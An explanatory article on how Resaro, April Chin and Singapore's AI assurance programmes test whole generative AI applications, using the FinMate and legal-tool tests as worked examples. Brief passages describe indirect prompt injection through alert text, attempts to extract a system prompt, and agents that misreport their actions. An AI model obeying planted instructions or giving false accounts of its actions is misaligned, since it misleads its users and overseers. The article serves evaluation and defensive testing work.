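# April Chin on testing generative AI applications in their context of use

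## April Chin, Resaro and the difference between a model and an application

April Chin is co-chief executive of Resaro, a company in Singapore and Munich that tests AI systems for the organisations that buy or run them. She and Resaro argue that a good test score for a general-purpose AI model does not show that a product built on that model is fit for its job. They think someone has to test the whole product, taking into account its users, tasks and risks.

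Chin, a former government official, has more than a decade of experience from the Singapore Administrative Service, which supplies the country's senior civil servants, according to *April Chin*, a speaker profile from the IAPP (an association of privacy professionals). She began working on responsible AI in 2019 at BasisAI, a Singapore company, where she encouraged businesses to build governance into how they deploy AI systems. She is also a fellow at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. Resaro sells the kind of testing she recommends, so it has a commercial interest in the argument for testing whole products, and that argument needs support from outside the company.

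### The terms, in one hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital wants software that reads a patient's colonoscopy reports, summarises them for the doctor and recommends when the patient should return for another examination. Changi General Hospital in Singapore has an application much like this. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that promotes AI testing, uses it as an example in its report on a 2025 testing programme.

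The hospital would start with a foundation model rather than train an AI model from scratch. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that many different products use. Other customers of the same developer might use it to draft emails or write code. The hospital or its supplier then adds a prompt (standing instructions sent to the model with every request), a connection to patient records, filters that block certain outputs, and a screen for the doctor. The application is the model plus all of these additions. The hospital is the deployer because it puts the application into use.

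If the recommendation has to follow the hospital's own guidelines, the usual design is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software searches the guidelines for passages relevant to the case and passes them to the model along with the patient's reports. The model then writes its answer from that material. Thirteen of the 17 applications in the foundation's report used RAG.

Developers commonly report how a model performs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A medical benchmark might hold a few thousand exam questions and an answer key. In model-level testing, a tester puts those questions to the bare model or checks whether it will give instructions for making a weapon. For application-level testing, the tester enters patient reports through the interface the doctor uses and compares the resulting summaries and recommendations with the ground truth. Here,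 the ground truth is the facts and the follow-up date that a qualified clinician has established for each patient.

How much an error matters depends on the context of use, meaning who uses the application, for which tasks, under which rules, and with what consequences if it goes wrong. The AI Verify Foundation gives the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report as an example. A standard metric for summaries may give every key claim in the source equal weight, so a summary with the wrong polyp count could still score well, even though that one mistake can make it worthless to the doctor.

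Model testing and application testing differ in what is tested, but they can use the same techniques. Testers ran benchmarks on finished applications in five of the foundation's 17 cases, to check for problems that are similar everywhere, such as toxic content or data leaks. They did not use benchmarks to check the accuracy of answers drawn from a deployer's internal documents, and probably could not have, since no standard answer key covers one company's files.

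An application-level test can also check steps before the final output. SoftServe tested the Changi application as a third party, having neither built nor deployed it. It started by comparing the finished summary and recommendation with a clinician's version. It then added a check on the facts the model had extracted from the source reports, and another on whether the recommendation matched the one those facts imply under the medical guideline's decision tree. These added checks help a developer tell a misread report from a misapplied guideline.

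### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

SoftServe did this work in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which Resaro also took part. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's government agency for the digital and media sectors, ran the pilot with its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. Josephine Teo, the country's minister for digital development and information, announced the pilot in Paris in February 2025, as recorded in IMDA's *Singapore announces new AI Safety initiatives at the global AI Action Summit* (2025). Companies signed up that month, testers worked through March and April, and the organisers presented the lessons in May, according to the timeline in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025).

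The organisers paired 17 deployers with 16 testing firms. About half of the 33 were in Singapore, and the others came from eight other places, including Canada, France, Taiwan and the United States. The applications included a concierge chatbot at Changi Airport, a tool at Standard Chartered that drafts emails to wealthy clients, and a service that checks suspected scams. Twelve served staff and five served customers or the public. Nine were in full production, seven were in beta or open only to selected users, and one was still in testing. Resaro had two of the pairings, one with the drug company MSD, whose use case stayed confidential, and one with Tookitaki, whose FinMate assistant helps money-laundering investigators.

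The exercise's entry rules applied the distinction between a model and an application. Testers had to test the application itself, not just the foundation model underneath, and had to come from outside the organisation that had built or deployed it. An application qualified only if it used at least one large language model or multimodal model (one that also handles images, audio or video) and was live or about to go live, which excluded proofs of concept. The exercise covered technical tests, not whether a company had followed the right internal procedures.

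IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how deployers ranked their risks and how testers designed and ran the tests, but did not ask to see the results. Those terms may well have made it easier for companies to join, but they also limit the pilot as evidence. The AI Verify Foundation could describe how the pairs chose risks, metrics and test data. It did not publish how many applications failed, or how many failures a test of the underlying model would have missed, and those numbers would bear most directly on Chin and Resaro's position. The tests were also small. Most testers ran a few hundred cases, and many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks.

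Resaro is a founding and premier member of the AI Verify Foundation and has contributed to its open-source testing tools, according to an announcement Resaro made before the pilot. In it, Chin, then managing partner and chief executive for Singapore, said such tools help in "levelling the playing field" for AI companies. The pilot's testers were independent of the companies they tested, but at least one of them had close ties to the body that ran the programme and wrote up its lessons.

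A standing programme followed. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) sets out much the same rules: the tests cover applications and not foundation models, outside testers run them, and the results stay between deployer and tester unless they choose to share them. Regulators may observe unless the participant refuses, and nobody certifies the application at the end. A testing firm has to show that it can distinguish testing a model from testing an application. By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Resaro tested one of them, a legal research tool from the Singapore Academy of Law.

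### What Chin has said in her own name

When the pilot began, Chin gave two reasons for joining in an article in the Singapore newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao*, which Resaro (2025) published in English translation. She said the pilot would let Resaro offer its services to a wider market. It would also give participating organisations "critical technical evidence" on the performance, safety and security of their AI applications, and so speed up adoption. She has since continued to present testing mainly as a way to get AI into use with justified confidence, and much less as a way to slow its adoption.

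She said more about the underlying problem in May 2025, when Resaro and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, held a forum on AI assurance for 35 experts. (Chia (2025), in *Investing in Trustworthy AI*, the welcome address by Temasek's deputy chief executive, gives the date as 26 May.) Chin (2025), in *Opening note by April Chin, Co-CEO of Resaro*, recalled working with data scientists and engineers five years earlier on her first AI testing framework, which aimed to turn governance frameworks into something a team could carry out. She compared the experience to "Let's Call the Whole Thing Off", the song about two people who cannot agree how to pronounce "potato". One side wanted an interpretable model and the other replied that its model was interpretable, but they did not share a definition of the word.

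Chin's complaint is about specification more than testing technique. Nobody can test for interpretability, fairness or accuracy until someone has said what observations would demonstrate it. That is easier to do for an application than for a model. A gastroenterologist can say what a usable colonoscopy summary must contain, but would struggle to say what a language model in general must do, because so much depends on what people build with it.

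In the same note, Chin defined AI assurance as the techniques, processes and practices that give confidence that an AI component or system works as intended. Six months later, the interviewers in ragTech's *Demystifying AI Assurance* (2025) asked her to explain the term without the words "safety", "alignment", "monitoring", "governance" and "risk". She called it the process of "measuring, evaluating, and communicating" whether an AI product meets the expectations of its stakeholders. The standard was now what stakeholders expect instead of what someone intended, and assurance now included communicating the result.

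In the interview, the groups Resaro considers are the operators who use a system, the engineers who build it, and the practitioners who oversee proper use and compliance. In the hospital these would be the doctors, the developers and the compliance staff. Patients are not included, although they are harmed by a wrong follow-up date, so somebody else has to hold expectations on their behalf. This is a gap in the November definition, because an application can meet all its stakeholders' expectations and still do harm if they expected too little. Chin partly addressed this when ragTech asked whether Resaro uses AI in its own tools. Resaro uses it to judge outputs and generate test data, but she said that confidence ultimately comes from experienced domain experts, engineers and data scientists. She also presented the AI Solutions Quality Index, Resaro's scoring method, as a way for people without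 technical training to state what they expect.

Chin returned to the gap between governance and engineering in April 2026 at Milipol TechX, a public-safety event in Singapore. In GovInsider's *AI for the frontline must be validated, not just deployed*, she says that turning a governance framework into something measurable is still difficult because people mean different things by transparency and explainability. She wanted engineers to understand what a system is optimised for, where its decision boundaries lie and, above all, the rare cases in which it "fails silently or suddenly". She also held that the operational decision-maker must take responsibility for a decision made with AI. By that standard, the doctor in the hospital is responsible for a follow-up date that the assistant proposed. She therefore has good reason to want evidence about the assistant itself, for which a benchmark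 score of the underlying model is a poor substitute.

A month later, Chin spoke about accreditation at ATxSummit, a technology conference in Singapore. The government had just announced a programme to recognise competent third-party testers. According to the AI Verify Foundation, she said accreditation provides independent evidence of how an AI product was built and how it will perform in the real world, and helps set a common vocabulary. *AI assurance emerges as the operational backbone of AI governance* (Galvez, 2026) lists her among the speakers who argued that governance increasingly depends on runtime controls, layered security and accredited outside testers.

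Her remark on accreditation is a little overstated. The programme assesses testing firms, and any evidence about a product has to come from the tests those firms then run. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that Resaro became one of the first five accredited firms in October 2026, after technical, operational and financial evaluations. Accreditation lasts one year. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said at the launch that it recognises specific testing competencies and does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system.

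None of these remarks sets out in full why a model's score does not settle whether an application is fit for use. That argument appears in texts Resaro published without a named author, and in work signed by her colleague Sebastian Hallensleben, whose arguments are his own. Resaro puts it most bluntly in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, an unsigned article on the FinMate test. The company writes that it joined the pilot out of "an urgent need to move beyond model-level benchmarks", and that many risks, including hallucinated content and bias, emerge only when the full system is in use. Resaro (2026) extended the point to purchasing when it announced a joint report with Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, saying that organisations typically buy on the strength of vendors' benchmark scores and demonstrations, which do not reliably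 predict performance under real conditions.

The word "only" in the FinMate article is too strong, because researchers routinely measure hallucination and bias in bare models and find a lot of both. It is more defensible to make the narrower claim that a hospital cannot tell from a model's hallucination rate on a benchmark how often its own assistant will get the polyp count wrong.

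## Why a model's test results do not settle whether an application is fit for use

The case for testing whole applications rests on three premises: failures arise from the combination of a model with prompts, retrieval, filters and users; benchmarks stay fixed while working conditions vary, and vendors optimise for the score; and how much error an organisation can tolerate depends on the use. All three appear in Resaro's publications, though neither the company nor Chin presents them as a single argument, and some have better evidence than others.

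### Failures that come from the combination

Resaro's most direct evidence comes from testing FinMate, the anti-money-laundering assistant. Resaro writes that the same language model could pass hallucination tests in one system and fail them in another, depending on prompt structure and subject matter. If so, a buyer cannot assume that a model's hallucination score applies to products built on it.

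Resaro published no figures to support this, so readers have only the tester's account of its own experience. It did not name the systems it compared or say how far apart their results were. The longer case study, AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025), describes the test data and itemises the costs, down to 10 Singapore dollars for generating test data, but contains no scores. FinMate has two modules, one that writes case narratives and one that answers investigators' questions. The case study lists the same model, Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, as producing the outputs of both, so comparing the modules' scores would have been a small but useful check on the claim.

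A model cannot quote a hospital guideline that the search step failed to fetch, however well it does on medical exam questions. Resaro found this kind of fault in a legal research tool, whose answers stuck to the sources it retrieved but whose search often missed the most relevant ones. Resaro's *The What, Why and How of Generative AI Application Testing*, which draws on tests in recruitment, financial crime compliance, healthcare writing and enterprise search, attributes "many" real-world problems to the way a model is connected to prompts, retrieval systems, tools and interfaces. This is reasonable, but "many" does not indicate what share of problems arise this way.

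Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures of the sort Resaro left out. (This example is not Chin's.) According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products it released that November are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of an earlier pair, explained that the safeguards at that time passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead.

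Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the pair it released in September, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of technical tasks for AI agents. Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* by the software blogger paddo (2026). Anthropic attributed the gap to the tasks on which its cyber safeguards intervened.

A gap of five points is modest, and it is the effect of one added component on one general benchmark. A deployer could see a much larger effect. Anthropic said in June that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but that average covers all kinds of customers. If a company built an assistant for microbiologists, most of its sessions would involve a topic the safeguards cover, so it would need to measure its own rate.

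Some faults, however, come from the model and recur in every product built on it. If a model rates job applicants differently by sex or race, it will tend to do so in every recruitment tool that uses it. The developer can retrain the model and improve all those tools at once, whereas a deployer can only reword the prompt, add a filter or switch to another model. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines, accordingly lists the model among the components to examine for bias.

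This objection is correct, and it limits how much the premise can prove. The model's score still does not forecast the application's performance, because a good filter may suppress a fault inherited from the model and a poor prompt may make it worse. But testing the application may reveal a problem without showing whether the model or something the deployer added caused it. IMDA therefore recommends testing the application's outputs as a whole and then its components, particularly when the outputs fall short.

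### Fixed benchmarks and changing conditions

In real use, an application has to handle noisy and incomplete data that a benchmark's fixed dataset leaves out. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* gives the example of a medical transcription tool that its vendor has benchmarked on studio-quality audio. In a hospital, the tool has to handle accents, background noise and people who interrupt each other.

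The example is hypothetical, so it includes no measured drop in accuracy. The vendor's score may be accurate for studio recordings, but the buyer is wrong to assume that it also holds on a busy ward.

Vendors also know which tests buyers look at. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Partnership on AI and Resaro argue that vendors optimise for benchmarks, and that buyers, who have no better evidence, cannot tell real capability from performance tuned to the test.

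Others hold the same view. Rumman Chowdhury and Mala Kumar lead two organisations, both called Humane Intelligence, that work on AI evaluation. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, they describe developers who choose tests that make their models look good or tailor prompts to those models, and they warn that a leaked benchmark can end up in a model's training data. They want companies to test individual product workflows, both before release and in production. Chowdhury's company is building infrastructure for real-world evaluations, so she, like Resaro, has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Evgeniou, Struever and Zuluaga Martínez (2025), writing for business leaders in *Fortune*, say that celebrated scores for graduate-level reasoning and abstract mathematics rarely reflect what a business needs.

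Mismatch and optimisation need different remedies. Keeping the test questions secret stops vendors from training on them, but studio audio will still sound different from a ward. Recording on real wards removes the mismatch, but vendors will tune their products to the recordings if they are public and sales depend on the score.

Application-level tests have these weaknesses too. Resaro tested FinMate on 700 prepared cases, all synthetic because no client data was available. The vendor's own staff spent about 30 hours helping to set up the environment and prepare data and documents. If buyers came to award contracts based on a letter grade from Resaro, vendors would aim for the grade. Partnership on AI and Resaro themselves describe testing as a snapshot that cannot guarantee long-term performance. But in an application-level test, a deployer can draw the cases from its own work and keep them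 from the vendor.

A bad benchmark score can be more useful than a good one, because it can rule out a product before anyone pays for a tailored test. Judging by the test data, Tookitaki's clients need narratives about Mandarin-language alerts as well as English ones, so a model that scored very badly on Mandarin could be rejected at this stage. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) leaves room for this kind of screening by accepting standard benchmarks as a starting point, especially early on, but it warns that a high leaderboard place does not guarantee fitness for deployment. Chowdhury and Kumar would use benchmarks later in a product's life, once the team knows what it needs to measure. They and the institute probably have different benchmarks in mind, since a general benchmark can help a team choose a model and a specific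 one can track a product.

Screening models by their test results works only when the application relies on the model for the ability being tested. A model that remembers little Singapore law might still do well in a research tool that retrieves the statutes for it. A buyer who rejected that tool because the model scored poorly on a closed-book law exam would be judging the application by its model's score, as the buyer of the transcription software did, but could turn down a good product rather than accept a bad one.

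### How much error a use can bear

The AI Verify Foundation contrasts a healthcare application, where very little hallucination may be acceptable, with an internal helpdesk for employees. Suppose each answers 500 questions a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which is ten wrong answers a day (the numbers are invented). Ten employees using the helpdesk open the wrong form and lose a few minutes, while ten patients may get the wrong dose or follow-up date. The harm to patients depends on how many of the errors a doctor catches. IMDA concludes that no baseline can apply to all applications, so each organisation has to set its own.

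The kind of error matters as well as the rate. Singapore AISI suggests that evaluators of a hiring tool might prioritize recall, the share of deserving candidates the tool finds. For content moderation, they might care more about precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules. The designer of a benchmark's scoring rule has to decide how to weigh recall against precision in advance, without knowing which matters more to a buyer.

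A difference in tolerance for error supports giving each application its own pass mark, but it does not by itself show that anyone needs to test the application. A hospital could simply hold the model's published error rate to a stricter limit than the helpdesk would. That would be a mistake only if the published rate does not hold in the hospital's own application. The added components and changed conditions are the reasons to expect that it will not.

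Calling a whole product low-risk can also mislead, because a company may be able to tolerate a wrong answer about leave forms from its internal helpdesk but not a leak of salaries. Partnership on AI and Resaro suggest that an internal chatbot probably needs less resistance to adversarial prompts (inputs written to make it misbehave) than a public one. Yet in the Singapore pilot, the testing firm Vulcan attacked a technology manufacturer's internal knowledge bot to see whether it would disclose confidential intellectual property.

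If every use has its own requirements, thousands of deployers may repeat similar tests. Two hospitals with similar assistants have no obvious reason to check separately for the same slurs. IMDA suggests using public benchmarks that are well designed and represent the application's context, because they save effort and allow similar applications to be compared. Its list of recommended benchmarks, some still in development, includes tests of factual knowledge about Singapore and Southeast Asia, resistance to hostile prompts, and undesirable content, with separate sets for Western, Singaporean and Southeast Asian contexts.

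IMDA lists no benchmark for biased decisions or data leakage. Each use has its own definition of fairness, and what an application can leak depends on which records it can access. The complaint about waste is therefore weak for these two risks, though it is strong for some others. Tailored tests are also expensive, and Partnership on AI and Resaro acknowledge that smaller organisations often cannot afford them.

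### What model-level and application-level tests can each find

The AI Verify Foundation calls work on model safety and capability "necessary, but not sufficient" for reliable applications. It also wants attention to shift from whether models are safe to whether finished applications work reliably. These are different recommendations, because a shift could mean moving effort away from model safety. The three premises justify adding application tests but not testing models less.

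Dangerous capabilities are the clearest case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company judged the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company assessed whether the model could speed up AI research, with outside testing by researchers at METR, an AI evaluation group. It raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after models behaved unexpectedly during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the system card for the November pair covers similar topics, including biological threats, autonomy and cyberattacks.

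A hospital testing a colonoscopy assistant would be unlikely to discover any of this, because its testers have little reason to ask the assistant how to make a nerve agent, and the product's filters might block the answer if they did. Even a perfect result at the hospital would not protect the public, because anyone who wanted a weapon could use the same model through a different product.

Anthropic ran the overall risk assessment on Mythos 5.1, which has the looser safeguards, although Fable 5.1 is the version on general release. That makes sense if the aim is to find out what the model could do when its safeguards fail, but the results describe a configuration most deployers do not use.

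Deployers also have trouble finding rare failures, because most testers in the pilot ran only a few hundred cases. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report, Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, estimates that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. That estimate is too low, and the correct figure is about 92,000. If each prompt has an independent 0.01% chance of triggering the failure, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* prompts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 3% for 300 prompts and 63% for 10,000. A developer can spread the cost of such a large test over every product built on the model, provided the failure does not depend on something a deployer has added.

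Many failures depend on what the deployer has added, and the model's developer is badly placed to test for them. It does not have a hospital's records, for example, and may not know the hospital's rules. In the pilot, Standard Chartered wanted to know whether its email generator followed regulations and internal requirements on giving investment advice. Fourtitude, which supplies a customer service chatbot to public agencies and utilities in Malaysia, was concerned about content that might offend the country's religious, cultural and racial sensitivities.

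Singapore AISI says the same risk takes different forms in a model and a product. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, while a customer service chatbot may invent a refund policy. An agent, which can act as well as answer, may pay the wrong refund or claim to have paid one when it has not. For a model, the concern about harmful content is mostly violence and crime, but for a product in finance or healthcare it extends to company policies and sector regulations.

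The institute's guidance is meant to include these local conditions in the test. Evaluators should reach the system the way its users do, with the same filters, tools and memory, in an environment isolated enough that the tests cannot disrupt live services. The tasks should resemble the actual work. For a medical documentation system, that means summarizing consultations between clinicians and patients rather than answering multiple-choice questions.

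For agents, the institute recommends checking both the result and how the agent reached it, and comparing the agent's actions with its own account of them. Evaluators can check each step against the intended sequence if the agent has to follow a set workflow. If it can choose its own route, that check could penalise a correct result, so it is more useful to check the outcome, such as whether the right file has the right changes.

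The guidance agrees closely with the pilot report, but this is weak corroboration because Singapore AISI adapted its testing process from IMDA's Starter Kit, and IMDA drew on the pilot when writing the kit. The institute also acknowledges that healthcare, law and finance still need rigorous benchmarks of their own, that results are hard to compare between deployments, and that evaluators struggle to analyse agents' long logs reliably and at scale.

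Dividing the work this way also means that a developer's changes can make a deployer's test results out of date. According to Anthropic's system card, the company released Fable 5.1 with safeguards adjusted to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch. A deployer that had measured how often Fable 5 blocked its users' legitimate questions would have had to repeat the test.

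## How tests are fitted to a particular use

Few deployers have the resources to test an application for every conceivable fault. In risk-based testing, the tester works out which failures would do the most harm in a particular use and puts most of the effort into those. Resaro described its version in its lessons from the FinMate test. The tester first states the context of use and what quality would be good enough in it, then picks the risks that matter in that context and makes the tests as broad and deep as those risks warrant. Resaro writes that people often overlook the first step, even though it sounds basic. Its own staff begin by studying the application's architecture and interviewing stakeholders.

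### Choosing the risks

IMDA's Starter Kit gives testers a list of risks to choose from. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* describes an earlier edition with four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Version 1.0, from January 2026, adds bias in decision making. The kit may also have influence outside Singapore, because the country has proposed an international standard that builds on it, ISO/IEC 42119-8. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the standard would cover benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately probing a system for weaknesses).

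IMDA suggests narrowing the list by writing down the common ways people will use the application, checking which of the five risks apply to each, and keeping those that could have serious consequences. Its example is a medical chatbot that summarises patient histories and gives triage advice. A summary may leave out a condition or invent one. Triage advice may be wrong, and it may steer some groups of patients towards a lower level of care, so bias goes on the list. Data leakage and adversarial prompts matter less because only staff use the chatbot.

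IMDA also lists factors that make a failure more or less likely, such as whether a person reviews the output and how the underlying model did in its developer's own tests. A model's score can therefore help a deployer decide what to test in the application.

IMDA recommends testing with at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more edge cases as the risk rises. It presents these numbers as good practice and gives no statistical basis for them.

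### The FinMate test

Banks use software that raises an alert when a customer or transaction may involve money laundering. An investigator then reviews the alert, decides what to do and records the reasons. To speed this up, the Smart Narration module in FinMate writes the case narrative from the alert data, without the investigator typing anything. FinMate's Copilot chatbot answers questions by choosing among several analytical tools and running them on internal data.

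According to AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate*, the case study of the test, Tookitaki gave priority to two risks because FinMate would run inside a company's own systems, with trusted employees as its users. The first was inaccuracy, since a wrong name or amount could lead to a wrong decision about a case or a breach of the regulations. The second was misuse by the bank's staff, who might ask for another customer's personal information, try to reach a database they had no right to see, or ask for tips on getting alerts closed automatically.

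That reasoning may have missed a risk, because even if the investigators are trustworthy, the people they investigate supply some of the data. If an alert includes free text such as a payment reference, a money launderer could write an instruction to the model there. IMDA's kit covers this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, but the published FinMate design includes no test for it.

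Resaro tested the accuracy of the narratives in four steps:

1. It created synthetic alerts modelled on high-risk cases, partly by hand and partly automatically. Because it had made the alerts, it knew the facts in each one, and these served as the ground truth.
2. It ran the alerts through FinMate in batches and collected the narratives.
3. A language model extracted the facts from each narrative. The narratives did not follow a consistent structure, so Resaro also had to write its own scripts to parse them.
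4. Software compared the extracted facts with the ground truth, using fixed rules for values such as amounts and dates, and a measure of word overlap for text.

The measure of word overlap gives more weight to rare words but ignores word order. "The customer matches the listed person" and "the customer does not match the listed person" would score as very similar, although an investigator would act on them in opposite ways. A tester using this measure would need another check for negation.

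Of the 400 narratives, 200 came from English alerts, spread across cases with up to two people, three or four people, and five or more. Another 100 came from Mandarin alerts. For the last 100, Resaro deliberately corrupted the data by filling blank fields with nonsense, misspelling names, entering negative ages and assigning categories that do not exist.

The damaged alerts are a small example of the specification problem Chin described, because it is hard to say what a correct narrative for them would be. If a record gives a customer's age as −34, a narrative that repeats it is faithful to its source but still wrong. It might be better for FinMate to flag the value or leave it out, but someone has to decide that before a tester can score the narrative. One lesson in the case study is that FinMate's instructions should state how to handle such anomalies.

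Resaro also sent the chatbot 300 queries, which covered all the tools it could call and included some with typos or colloquial language. To test for misuse, Resaro's staff collected queries that broke standard anti-money-laundering policies, generated random variations of them and checked automatically whether the chatbot refused. Resaro also needed ordinary queries, because a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on misuse. The case study does not give the number of each type among the 300.

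Resaro's staff spent about 120 hours on the work, and Tookitaki's spent 30. Direct costs were roughly 290 Singapore dollars: 10 for generating test data, 180 for producing FinMate's outputs and 100 for evaluating them. Hewlett Packard Enterprise provided most of the language model service free, but it would have cost only about $6 at market prices. The main expense was therefore staff time, much of which went into creating and checking realistic cases.

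### Precision and recall on one alert

Resaro scored the narratives on precision and recall. Precision is the share of facts in the narrative that are correct. Recall, which IMDA also calls completeness, is the share of facts in the ground truth that the narrative gives correctly.

In an invented example, an alert has ten facts in its ground truth. FinMate's narrative contains eight claims, six of them correct. Of the other two, one gives an amount as 84,000 dollars instead of 48,000, and one mentions an earlier alert that never happened. The narrative also leaves out three facts: the destination country, the date the account was opened and an instruction to escalate the case.

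- Precision = 6 correct facts ÷ 8 stated facts = 75%
- Recall = 6 correct facts ÷ 10 true facts = 60%

The invented earlier alert lowers only precision, and the three omissions lower only recall. The wrong amount lowers both, because the narrative gives a false figure and omits the true one. According to IMDA, Resaro used low precision as the sign of hallucination.

A tester needs both precision and recall, because a narrative that gave only one correct fact would have 100% precision but 10% recall. A narrative that copied the entire alert would score perfectly on both but save the investigator no time, so IMDA suggests also measuring how short a summary is compared with its source.

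Neither number reflects how much each fact matters. Leaving out the instruction to escalate lowers the narrative's recall by ten points, the same as leaving out the date the account was opened. Resaro did design its test to check specifically for "critical instructions" as well as names, dates and amounts. A deployer could also report results for critical facts separately, so that good results on minor facts cannot make up for a missing escalation instruction.

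### What a few hundred cases can show

Resaro has not published the result, but suppose the chatbot handled all 300 queries correctly. If each query has the same independent chance *p* of causing a failure, the chance that all *n* queries pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that all 300 pass is 4.9%. A tester who wants 95% confidence can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

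The same formula gives the limits for other sample sizes:

| Tests with no failures | Example | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | IMDA's minimum for a narrow topic | 9.5% |
| 100 | FinMate's Mandarin narratives | 3.0% |
| 300 | FinMate's chatbot queries | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | The guest estimate in the pilot report | 0.03% |

The upper limit on the failure rate for misuse alone must be higher than 1%, because only some of the 300 queries were attempts at misuse. If there were 60 of them (an invented number), the true failure rate could still be almost 5% even if FinMate handled every one correctly. Resaro writes that its testing helped to confirm that FinMate's governance controls were "airtight", but a few hundred queries cannot show that, whatever the results were.

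The guest estimate of 10,000 prompts for a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time is too low, because that many prompts produce one failure on average but can easily produce none. The correct figure is about 92,000, which comes from solving 0.9999ⁿ = 0.0001 to get *n* = ln 0.0001 ÷ ln 0.9999. IMDA repeats the 10,000 figure in a footnote to the Starter Kit, so testers who rely on the kit may plan samples that are about a ninth of the size they need.

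Even the correct formula is optimistic for a test like FinMate's, because it assumes that the queries are independent and that they resemble what investigators will really ask. A tester learns less from 20 variations of one forbidden request than from 20 different requests. Resaro also had no client data to check whether its queries were realistic, so its results apply most directly to the kind of queries it generated.

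Small samples are useful for finding common faults. If a fault affects 5% of narratives, a tester who runs 100 has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. It is much harder to measure how common the fault is. Five faulty narratives out of 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, so a modest difference between the English and Mandarin results could easily be due to chance.

Some tests are easier to enlarge than others. Every misuse query has the same correct response, a refusal, so a tester can add thousands without writing an answer key. For each new narrative, someone has to check that the synthetic alert is realistic and its facts are consistent.

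### The legal research tool

Resaro's test of a legal research tool shows why scoring the parts of an application separately can help. The tool uses RAG to answer lawyers' questions from national case law and legislation. Partnership on AI and Resaro do not name its operator, but the description matches the Singapore Academy of Law application in AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That application answers one question at a time.

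Qualified lawyers have little tolerance for error and need to cite authoritative sources, so Resaro chose to test three things. The first was whether answers were correct and complete. The second was whether someone could get the tool to reveal confidential information such as its system prompt. Resaro measured this as the share of attempts that succeeded. The third was whether answers were consistent. Resaro repeated questions word for word, then changed the spelling, vocabulary or tone while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the legal conclusion stayed the same.

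Resaro used two measures for the first concern. Correctness was the share of claims in a reference answer that also appeared in the tool's answer. Faithfulness was the share of claims in the tool's answer that the retrieved documents supported. Correctness in this sense is a form of recall, so an answer could contain every claim in the reference, add a false one and still score 100%. The false claim would lower the faithfulness score if nothing in the retrieved documents supported it.

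IMDA compares RAG to an open-book exam, in which a student can fail by misreading the right chapter or by opening the wrong one. The legal tool scored high on faithfulness but low on retrieval quality, so its weakness was in finding the right passages.

A hypothetical question shows how a single score could hide this. Suppose the reference answer makes eight claims based on five court decisions, and the tool's search finds only two of those decisions. The tool then makes four claims, all of which the retrieved documents support and three of which appear in the reference answer. Faithfulness is 100%, correctness is 38%, and the search has found 40% of the relevant decisions. Someone who saw only the faithfulness score would think the tool was excellent. Engineers could tell from the correctness score that something was wrong, but without the search score to show them where, they might rewrite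 the prompt or buy a better model, neither of which would retrieve the missing decisions.

The low retrieval score calls for some caution, however. Calculating such a score usually requires a list of the documents the search should have found. IMDA warns that this list is difficult to make when documents overlap, because several may answer the same question. Court decisions often overlap in this way, so a search could be marked down for returning a different but equally good decision. Partnership on AI and Resaro do not explain how the test decided which sources were most relevant, and they describe the scores only as high and low.

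Resaro published the designs of the FinMate and legal tests but no scores from either, which the programmes' rules allow. Other testers can copy the methods, but they cannot tell how well either product did or whether the tests found more than a cheaper method would have.

### Practice across the pilot

Resaro's choices were fairly typical of the pilot. Testers prioritised inaccuracy most often, in 15 of the 17 cases. They used simulated edge cases in ten, test data made for the particular use in nine, adversarial red teaming in seven and benchmarks in five, and some combined several methods. AI Verify Foundation counts Resaro's damaged alerts as simulation.

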